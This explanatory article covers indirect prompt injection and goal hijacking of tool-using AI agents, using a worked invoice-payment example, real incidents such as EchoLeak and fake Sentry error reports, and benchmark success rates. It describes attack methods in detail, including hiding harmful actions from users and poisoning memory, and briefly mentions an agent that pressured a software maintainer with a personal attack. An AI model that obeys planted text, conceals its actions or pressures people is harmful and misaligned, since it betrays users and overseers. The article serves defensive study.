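# Goal hijacking of AI agents: how it works, how limits on actions reduce it, and why it is hard to detect from an agent's trajectory

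## What an agent, a trajectory and a hijacking are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using software tools, for example to read mail, search files, book travel or move money. In goal hijacking, an attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, rather than breaking into the program. The agent then starts to follow those instructions alongside the user's or in place of them. The user may not notice, because the agent can still finish the original task.

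Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual name for the technique, indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Perez and colleagues had already studied plain prompt injection, in which the attacker types the input directly. They showed that it could turn an application built on GPT-3 away from its original goal or make it reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants text in data that another person's application will retrieve. Greshake and colleagues made this attack work against Bing's GPT-4 chat.

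Other names followed as models gained tools. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, lists agent hijacking under "Tool Misuse", where it refers to the CAISI post. The guide also lists it under "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", a wider category that includes malicious tools and attacks that trap an agent in endless self-analysis. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of risks whose first entry is "Agent Goal Hijack". The press release for the same list (OWASP, 2025) uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking". The terms overlap almost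 entirely, but it is useful to keep "injection" for the attack and "hijacking" for its effect when it succeeds.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model first receives a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. It then writes either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the call and appends the result, called an observation, to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and writes its next call.

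*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes ReAct, the common form of this loop, in which the model also writes out some reasoning before each action. *AttriGuard* (2026) specifies that the run ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

In notation, let *u* be the user's request, *a*ₜ the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ the observation that comes back. Leaving aside the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which stay fixed, the model has before it at step *t*

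*H*ₜ = (*u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

and it picks *a*ₜ on the basis of *H*ₜ. The trajectory is the full record once the task is over, (*u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ). Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, a collection of labelled trajectories, add two things to the record: the model's reasoning at each step, and a description of the user's world, meaning who the user is, which organisation they belong to and whom they know. The second addition matters more than it might seem to. Nobody can tell from an email address alone that it belongs to a stranger.

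Each tool call is a pair *a* = (*f*, *x*), with *f* the tool and *x* its arguments. The action space is the set of all such pairs open to the agent:

*A* = {(*f*, *x*) : *f* is one of the agent's tools and *x* is an argument that *f* accepts}

*AgentVisor* (2026) defines the action space in nearly the same way, as the product of functions and arguments, plus the option of making no call. *LivePI* (2026) also counts plain-text replies as actions. An agent with only a few tools can have a very large action space, because a payment tool alone adds one action for every combination of payee and amount. Developers can therefore shrink the action space by removing a tool or by restricting the arguments a tool accepts.

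### An invoice to pay

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment for testing such attacks, includes a banking case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to their own account. An office version of this case could involve a bookkeeper whose AI assistant has eight tools: `read_email`, `search_files`, `read_file`, `look_up_supplier`, `open_web_page`, `add_calendar_event`, `send_email` and `make_payment`. The first five fetch information. For example, `look_up_supplier` returns the firm's own record of a supplier, including the account number on file. The last three add a calendar entry, send a message or move money.

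The bookkeeper types, "Please pay the Larkfield Paper invoice that came in this morning." The invoice is genuine, but the email it came in quotes an earlier exchange that included several outsiders. In two of the three runs below, one of those outsiders is an attacker who wrote a few lines of instructions for the assistant in the quoted text.

| Step | Clean run | Files go to a stranger | Account number changes |
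|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_email` (inbox): list of new messages | the same | the same |
| 2 | `read_email` (Larkfield message): invoice 2041, €1,840, account ending 4471 | the same invoice, plus injected text | the same invoice, plus injected text |
| 3 | `search_files` ("Larkfield order"): an order for €1,840 | `search_files` ("customer contracts"): three files | `search_files` ("Larkfield order"): an order for €1,840 |
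| 4 | `make_payment` (€1,840, account ending 4471) | `send_email` (unknown address, three files attached) | `make_payment` (€1,840, account ending 9026) |
| 5 | `send_email` (Larkfield: payment sent) | `make_payment` (€1,840, account ending 4471) | `send_email` (Larkfield: payment sent) |
| 6 | | `send_email` (Larkfield: payment sent) | |

All three runs end with the same message to the bookkeeper: the invoice is paid.

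In the second run Larkfield still gets its money, but the attacker also gets the contracts. The assistant has permission for every call it makes, and the clean run also includes searching files and sending email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats this as typical of agents, where the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions that need not be harmful individually. The third run is even harder to spot. It has the same five tool names in the same order as the clean run, and the assistant's actions differ only in one argument of one call. Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention a review of 78 papers on prompt injection that lists such "parameter manipulation" as a separate family of attacks.

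They also write each run as a string, with one letter per step: B for a benign step, I for the point where an injection enters that the agent later acts on, H for a hijacked step, and F for a failed injection, which the agent reads and refuses. The clean run is BBBBB. The file theft is BIHHBB, a "partial hijack", in which the agent serves the attacker for a step or two and then returns to the user's task. In a "full hijack", it never returns. The run with the changed account is BIBHB, or "delayed execution", because a benign step lies between the injection and its effect. If the assistant had read the planted lines and still paid the right account, the string would be BFBBB.

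The label I applies to the result of a call. The assistant's own action at step 2 is opening the email, which is what the bookkeeper wanted. These strings are also rules for building a synthetic collection, and they allow only one injection per trajectory, although real attackers can plant several.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this example can write some lines that the assistant will read. In the standard setting described by *ActGuard* (2026), the attacker cannot change the user's request, the system instructions, the agent's way of choosing actions, or the tools. The attacker gains the use of someone else's permissions, and security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. OWASP describes a version in which the agent holds higher privileges than its user. The invoice example differs because the bookkeeper could have made either payment personally,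 and it is the outsider who is using someone else's authority.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot about the agent. Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, and assume that the attacker knows the prompt format and the description of every tool. They treat knowledge of the user's task separately. An attacker may know the exact task and the files involved, or may know only that the target is, say, an email assistant, and so need text that works across many tasks. Someone who writes into an email thread about an unpaid invoice can easily guess the likely task, so they know almost as much as the first kind of attacker without any inside information.

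Two related attacks fall partly or wholly outside this threat model. Chu describes tool servers that hide instructions in the descriptions of their own tools, which breaks the assumption that the tools are sound. He also describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory during one search and influence an unrelated session weeks later. In the second attack, the attacker still writes only content, but a trajectory covers a single task, so the record of the later session may not include the injection.

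In the setting of Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the defender sees the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, but does not know what the attacker intends. The defender also cannot sort the observations by origin, because legitimate and planted text are strings in the same field of the data. This limit is specific to the data, since a mail system could in principle record who wrote which part of a message.

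### One channel for instructions and data

A line in a quoted email can hijack the assistant because the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model processes text. Before each step, software joins the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result so far into one sequence, with short markers to show what each part is. Hofer and colleagues stress that only these markers separate the parts. The network uses the same machinery to process the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's lines, and a model trained to follow instructions is likely to follow them whatever their source.

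CAISI sees this as a new case of an old security problem, in which systems don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Greshake and colleagues had earlier compared a model processing text it retrieves from outside sources to running arbitrary code.

A rule that nothing in a tool result counts as an instruction would fail on ordinary work, because some tasks require the agent to follow instructions found there. *RAISED* (2026), a proposal for training models to withstand injections, gives the example of a tool result that asks the agent to confirm something by entering a code from the user's inbox, which the user's task may well require. Similarly, the Larkfield invoice tells the reader what amount to pay, which account to pay it to and what number to quote, and the bookkeeper wants the assistant to follow these instructions. The assistant therefore has to work out which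 of an outsider's instructions the user's request covers, and it can't do that just from a marker showing that the text came from a tool.

### Jailbreaks, errors and misbehaviour that starts in the model

People often confuse hijacking with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, according to Hofer and colleagues, the adversary is typically the user, who wants the model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a hijacking, the user is the victim, and the requested action can be ordinary and permitted, such as a payment of €1,840 or an email with three attachments. A model that reliably refused every dangerous request would still need another reason to refuse these.

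The wrong payment could also happen without an attacker. The assistant might misread a digit or copy the account number from another supplier's invoice. Researchers study such procedural failures separately, and even these are hard to locate. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report on Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs in which experts marked the decisive mistake; the best automated method found the right step 14.2% of the time. An attacker could also send a forged invoice that lists their own account number but contains no instructions to the assistant. The assistant would then be wrong about a fact while doing what the bookkeeper asked, and a human clerk could fall for the same invoice. This would be fraud without an injected instruction, though the tool calls could match the third run exactly.

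Misbehaviour can also begin in the model. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested what agents do when they meet obstacles to their goals by giving the company's model Claude control of an email account at a fictional firm. The model learned about its situation from the emails, but no outside attacker was directing it. Anthropic has since pointed to a case outside the laboratory. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

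OWASP's Top 10 lists the two separately, with "Agent Goal Hijack" as its first entry and "Rogue Agents" as its tenth. The threat guide separates them less clearly. Its summary table describes misaligned behaviour as arising without direct malicious input, but the longer description a few pages later includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because an operator who traces a leak to an email knows which source to distrust and which steps to undo, while a leak that began in the model has no such source to block.

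### What "goal" means

An agent's goal is the task that its actions serve. Researchers judge it from behaviour, so they can call a goal hijacked without claiming that what the agent wants has changed. *ActGuard* counts an attack as successful when the agent executes one of the attacker's target actions at any later step. Debenedetti and colleagues use a program to inspect the simulated bank or mailbox afterwards and check whether the attacker's task is done. *AgentSys* (2026) measures how far the run diverges from the one that would have taken place without the injected text.

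These tests can give different results. If the assistant searched for the customer contracts on the attacker's behalf and then stopped, Pinjari and Saint-Germain would count a hijacking, because at least one action served the attacker, but a check for leaked files would not. The difference can be large. In WASP, a test of web agents that they cite, simple injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

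Divergence from the clean run is too broad a test for hijacking on its own. An assistant that reads the planted lines, ignores them and emails the bookkeeper a warning has diverged without doing anything for the attacker. A model may also act differently when given the same task twice, as CAISI notes. Asking whether some action served the attacker avoids both problems, but someone then has to judge whom an action serves, and the tool call alone may not be enough to tell. For example, a payment to the account ending 9026 would be correct if Larkfield had changed banks.

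## How injected text changes what an agent is working towards

Before the attacker's lines in the Larkfield email can lead the agent to move any money, the attacker must place them, the agent must retrieve them, and the model must accept them as part of its task. The agent's plan then changes, and so do its actions. Afterwards the agent may return to what the user asked for. A defender can break this chain at several points, though none of them is easy to secure.

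### The stages of an attack

Placing the text usually takes little effort. The attacker in the invoice example only has to reply to an email thread, while an attacker on the web needs a page that agents are likely to find. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a security company's report on two live scams, describes sites packed with search terms to attract agents. The scammers hid their instructions from human visitors by positioning them off the edge of the screen. An operator can stop an attack at this stage only by controlling who can write to the agent's sources. That works for an internal wiki but not for a firm's inbox, which has to accept mail from strangers.

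The planted text has no effect until the agent fetches it, so the bookkeeper won't trigger it by paying the invoice by hand. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. This could happen with an agent that sorts mail as it arrives.

A developer can keep outsiders' messages out of the agent's searches, or run a filter over each result before the model reads it. Filters can flag harmless text and miss real injections. When Google searched public web pages for well-known injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, many of them from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Researchers also got an email past Microsoft's filter by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down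 ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that training such filters requires good collections of real injections, which are scarce.

If injected text reaches the model, the model can still refuse to follow it. Training makes refusal more likely, and developers can also put a warning in the system prompt, but this may not be enough. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports tests in which coding agents ran an attacker's code despite an instruction to ignore untrusted data.

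A model that accepts the injected text changes its plan. In a simple agent loop, the plan is only whatever the model writes next, so the change can happen within one step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain give an example in which a bank customer asks an agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up a credit score and a balance, then the fees. The fee result includes an invented policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address. In its next thought, the agent accepts this as a security requirement, then registers the outsider as a payment beneficiary. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could intervene after that thought and before the call. However, the whole trajectory was written by a language model instructed to make the agent believe the policy, and a real agent may not state its change of plan so plainly. Another option is to have the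 agent fix its plan before it reads anything from outside, so that injected text cannot add a step.

Once the agent has chosen a call, software outside the model can still refuse to run it. A rule could block payments to accounts that aren't in the supplier records, or hold every payment until the bookkeeper approves it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The bookkeeper's assistant meets all three, and removing any one would prevent the theft of the contracts. Removing its access to the contracts or to outgoing mail would not protect the payment, though, because an attacker can change an account number without stealing any data.

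Once the agent has acted, a defender can only limit the damage. For example, a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but there is no way to undo the disclosure of a contract that a stranger has already read.

### Why models comply

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Will the User Ever Know?* that a model can mistake outside text for a command from the user when the boundaries between sources are unclear. Even so, models often ignore planted text. Whether they follow it seems to depend partly on whether it appears relevant to the task and whether it appears to come from an authority.

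Agents typically reject a blunt demand to drop everything because it has nothing to do with the user's task, according to *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of tests for attacks that unfold over many steps. Its simulated attacker therefore adds steps that link the user's task to the attacker's goal. In one example, the user wants a calendar event and the attacker wants an email sent. A mailbox search between the two makes sending an email look like a natural next step. The organisers of a public hacking competition similarly chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). By this reasoning, an assistant paying an invoice would be more likely to accept new payment details than a request for customer contracts.

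An attacker can also imitate a source the agent has reason to trust, such as a company policy, a system notice or a tool's advice. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes planted error reports that looked exactly like repair guidance from Sentry, an error-tracking service. Tenet's researchers argue that a coding agent, unlike a developer, cannot check whether a real crash produced the report.

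People fall for false authority too, and one of the scam sites that Zscaler found asked human visitors for the same payment as agents. Agents may differ partly in what they have to compare a claim with. Zscaler's other case was a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented the site as the official address. None of 26 models accepted the fake when they were also shown the genuine site. Without the genuine site, only GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the fake appeared among other sources, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the fake appeared alone. One error in each condition is weak evidence that an independent reference helps. In the invoice example, `look_up_supplier` would provide one.

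### Full hijack, partial hijack and delayed execution

In the notation of Pinjari and Saint-Germain, every hijacked trajectory starts with one or more Bs and then an I, and its shape depends on what follows.

| Shape | After the I | Invoice example | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | only hijacked steps, to the end | The assistant finds the contracts, emails them to the stranger and stops. Larkfield gets no money. | BIHH |
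| Partial hijack | one or two hijacked steps, then benign ones | The assistant emails the contracts, then pays Larkfield and confirms the payment. | BIHHBB |
| Delayed execution | benign steps, one hijacked step, then benign ones | The assistant checks the order, pays the wrong account and confirms the payment. | BIBHB |

The full hijack is the easiest for the user to notice because their task remains undone. Even if the assistant's last message were reassuring, Larkfield would eventually send the user a reminder.

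A partial hijack can happen in two ways that are both written BIHHBB in the notation. In the trajectories that Pinjari and Saint-Germain generated, the agent returns to the user's task because it realises that something is wrong, and its reasoning has to name the problem. In the invoice example, the assistant returns because it has finished the attacker's task. Only the agent that noticed the problem acknowledges it in the log and might warn the user.

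Delayed execution can happen without the attacker asking for a delay. The assistant looks for the order before it pays, so the false account number stays in its context until the payment step. Someone who checked only the tool call right after the suspicious email would see an ordinary file search.

A resisted injection, such as BFBBB, also leaves the attacker's text in the log, so finding it there doesn't settle whether the attack worked.

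Real runs can fall outside these patterns. If the assistant had checked the order first, then found and emailed the contracts, and then paid Larkfield, the run would be BIBHHBB. It wouldn't count as a partial hijack, because a benign step follows the I, or as a delayed execution, because it has two hijacked steps.

### Changes smaller than a new goal

In a full hijack, the attacker's goal replaces the user's. Most other ways of redirecting an agent leave the user's task in place, at least nominally.

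The simplest way for injected text to change an agent's goal is to add a side task, as in the theft of the contracts. A side task leaves extra calls in the log, while changing an argument, as in the payment to the account ending 9026, adds none.

An attacker can sometimes get the same result without giving any instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain include two such families of attack. In one, a false fact sends the agent down a valid but wrong path, and in the other, a false premise changes what it treats as most important. For example, an outsider in the email thread could write that Larkfield has moved to another bank and give the account ending 9026. The assistant would infer that it should pay that account. As with the forged invoice, a filter that looks for commands would find none. A false note that Larkfield had already received the money would be even harder to trace, because the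 assistant would make no payment and the log would contain no wrong call.

Jiang and colleagues also describe an attack through an agent's long-term memory. The attacker plants notes about the user's supposed habits in an email, a code comment and a product listing, and the agent stores them as preferences. Later the user asks the agent to post each line of a text file on social media. The agent retrieves the false preferences, infers from them that the user has already separated private material from public, and posts a line containing a social security number.

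If the bookkeeper's assistant stored a false account number in this way, the sequence for next month's payment could be BBHB. This doesn't fit the patterns above, because the I is in an earlier session. Anyone investigating the misdirected payment would need to know where each stored memory came from.

The slowest method is what Jiang and colleagues call objective drifting. Their example is a shopping agent told to prefer low prices. The attacker adds remarks favouring a particular brand to product descriptions and search results. Each remark looks harmless by itself, but over many pages the agent's choices shift. The invoice task is too short for this, but a longer task could be vulnerable. Suppose the bookkeeper asked the assistant to compare a dozen paper suppliers and pick the cheapest. An attacker who slipped comments about fast delivery into several of the quotations might get the assistant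 to rank the suppliers by speed instead. It would then be difficult to identify the first hijacked step, since no single step marks the change of goal.

*AgentLAB* contains 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments, and Jiang and colleagues found that defences built for single exchanges did not reliably stop these longer attacks. However, their attacker can watch the agent's actions and replies and adjust the next piece of text in response, which many real attackers cannot do. A stranger in an email thread, for example, sees only the messages and payments that come back.

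### What the user sees

The user usually reads only the agent's final message. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful injections from simulated runs with four models, and had another model judge whether the final message revealed the attack. The agent had stopped straight after the attacker's task in 71% of the cases where the message revealed the attack, and had gone back to the user's task before writing the message in 68% of the cases where it didn't.

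Their explanation is that an agent's last message tends to be about the last thing it did. An assistant that emails the contracts and then pays Larkfield, as the user asked, will therefore report the payment and leave out the email, without necessarily intending to deceive. Around 30% of the cases in each group showed the opposite pattern, so the order of work can't be the whole explanation.

When injected text changes an action's argument, the agent doesn't have to return to the user's task afterwards, because the hijacked step also appears to complete it. The assistant then confirms the hijacked payment to the bookkeeper, who would notice the change only if the message included the account number and they knew the right one.

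Attackers can also tell an agent to hide what it has done. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. A judge model scored that message in 34 of the 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the planted text gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks complete, so the user misses the deadline. Participants had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause.

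A user could open the log of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They also note that the leading providers typically don't show users a model's raw reasoning.

### Cases from use

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak private data. Ravia explains that the employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, without opening the email or clicking on anything. Copilot then put sensitive data into a web address in its answer, which the browser contacted automatically. The attackers could also get Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it listed. Because Copilot sent the data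 out through its reply, a log of tool calls alone could have looked like an ordinary search.

The demonstration worked against the real product, and Ravia knows of no setting that a customer could have changed to prevent it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the findings came out on 11 June. Aim rated the severity at 9.3, in the critical range, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. That score describes what an attack could have done. Microsoft's disclosure stated that nobody had exploited the flaw, and the company confirmed to Aim that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the flaw was in a product in actual use.

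In June 2026 Tenet published an attack on coding agents that it calls "agentjacking". Sentry accepts error reports from anyone who has a website's public key, which is visible in the site's code by design. An attacker can therefore send a false report with a harmful command as its suggested fix. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with the open errors, the agent reads the report and runs the command with the developer's permissions. Muncaster reports a success rate of 85% across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

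Tenet counted 2,388 organisations to which outsiders could send false reports, but this doesn't show that a coding agent at each of them would read one. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives stronger evidence: assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, so the method worked outside Tenet's own systems. Neither Muncaster nor The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports a victim of a criminal attack. Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its underlying cause, and added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text.

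People other than security researchers also put injected text on live websites. In April 2026 Google reported on its search for such text in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and had people check what remained. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google judged these unsophisticated.

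The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no absolute number. The search covered an archive that leaves out most social media, and looking for known phrases would probably miss text written like the EchoLeak email, which reads as a note to a human.

The security company Forcepoint published ten prompt injections from live sites in the same month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one with full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another intended to make coding tools delete files, but mentions no victims. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling.

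The clearest criminal attempt is the payment scam in Zscaler's report, which news outlets covered in July 2026. The scammers set up a site that looked like documentation for programming software. They hid text in it telling agents that buying a licence for about $3 could fix an error. Zscaler also linked the scammers to ten software repositories that pointed to similar sites.

Zscaler's researchers tested 26 models in an agent that had a payment tool with no spending limit. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money, although the company calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none were for the small amount the site requested. Those payments are therefore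 no evidence that a hijacked agent paid, though one could have paid by card, which the site also accepted.

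## How often hijacking succeeds against current models

AgentDojo tests agents for hijacking in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. The invoice example is modeled on its banking case. CAISI explains that each scenario pairs a user task with an injected task, and the agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injected task.

AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent completed the user task. Without that check, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. In the invoice example, an assistant that emails the contracts and then pays Larkfield passes the user-task check even though the attack succeeded. An assistant that pays the wrong account fails it. If the assistant stops as soon as it reads the planted lines, the attack fails, but the invoice stays unpaid. A defence that frequently makes the agent stop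 will therefore lower its measured utility.

The attack success rate can mean two things in published results. Some testers divide successes by attempts, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The same test can give a rate below 1% by the first method and a third by the second.

### Attacks made for the model under test

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The model is long out of date, but the tests show how much the measured success rate depends on who wrote the attacks.

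The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the workspace setting, and tested them on user tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks, so it can't have depended on the details of one request. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they weren't designed for.

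The upgraded Sonnet resisted almost nine in ten injections when CAISI used existing attacks, a large improvement over its predecessor. The improvement didn't extend to attacks written specifically for the new model. CAISI would have missed this weakness if it had tested only the existing attacks. Real attackers can rewrite a few lines of text as often as they like, which is the main argument for adaptive testing.

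Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic dropped one benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the company's tests of the model. A high score on an old collection of attacks may not show that a model can resist newer ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) as finding that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

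In its other experiment, CAISI tried each of five injected tasks 25 times. The tasks ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to carrying out a ransom attack, in which the agent sends away the user's five largest files and deletes the originals. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. Success rates varied widely between tasks. For example, the agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, but attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded much less often.

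### The public competition

In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Participants succeeded against every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called text-based tools, like the bookkeeper's assistant (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents operating a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

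These rates leave out some hijackings, because most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, concealed or not, in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

Because participants knew more than most real attackers would, Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. That seems fair for the attacker's knowledge but less so for effort, since the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Most models ran with extended reasoning off, which may have made some of them easier to hijack.

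More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and found only a weak correlation that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. A model's developer mattered more than its capability, which suggests that robustness depends largely on how a company trains its models.

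### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in this test, worked on Opus 4.5.

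Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit something basic in how models follow instructions, whereas weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which supports the idea that models share a weakness.

An attacker who doesn't know which model runs the bookkeeper's assistant can therefore develop the text against the most robust model available and expect it to have a fair chance of working on the others. Testers, however, learn little about a strong model from attacks collected on weak ones. Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same models.

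### Figures from the developers

The competition's models date from 2025. Gray Swan, the security company that hosted it, has since built a benchmark with a new set of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

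On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model from a developer other than Anthropic. Against GPT 5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT 5.6, they succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases and on a single attempt in 3.1%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. However, the attacks were fixed and had not been written for Opus 5.

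Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who revise their text based on the results of earlier attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The tests differ in their tasks, attackers and number of attempts, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

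| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) |
| Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) |
| Web browsing, 10 attempts | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

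Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.8 in every row, but the order of the other models changes from row to row. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, but attacks through a web page succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. A company choosing a model for a browsing agent would learn little from the coding results.

The coding test is also less adaptive than it looks, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had improved its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic applied it to the new ones. In the screen test, Shade worked directly against the test cases. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is a reason to put more weight on tests like the screen test, although 14 scenarios is a small number.

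Extended reasoning had no consistent effect. It reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing.

Additional safeguards reduced most of these rates further. Anthropic uses classifiers called probes to check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The probes cut the rate for Opus 5 in coding from 0.56% to 0.18%. For browsing, Anthropic tested auto mode, which adds a second classifier to the probes that can block dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios.

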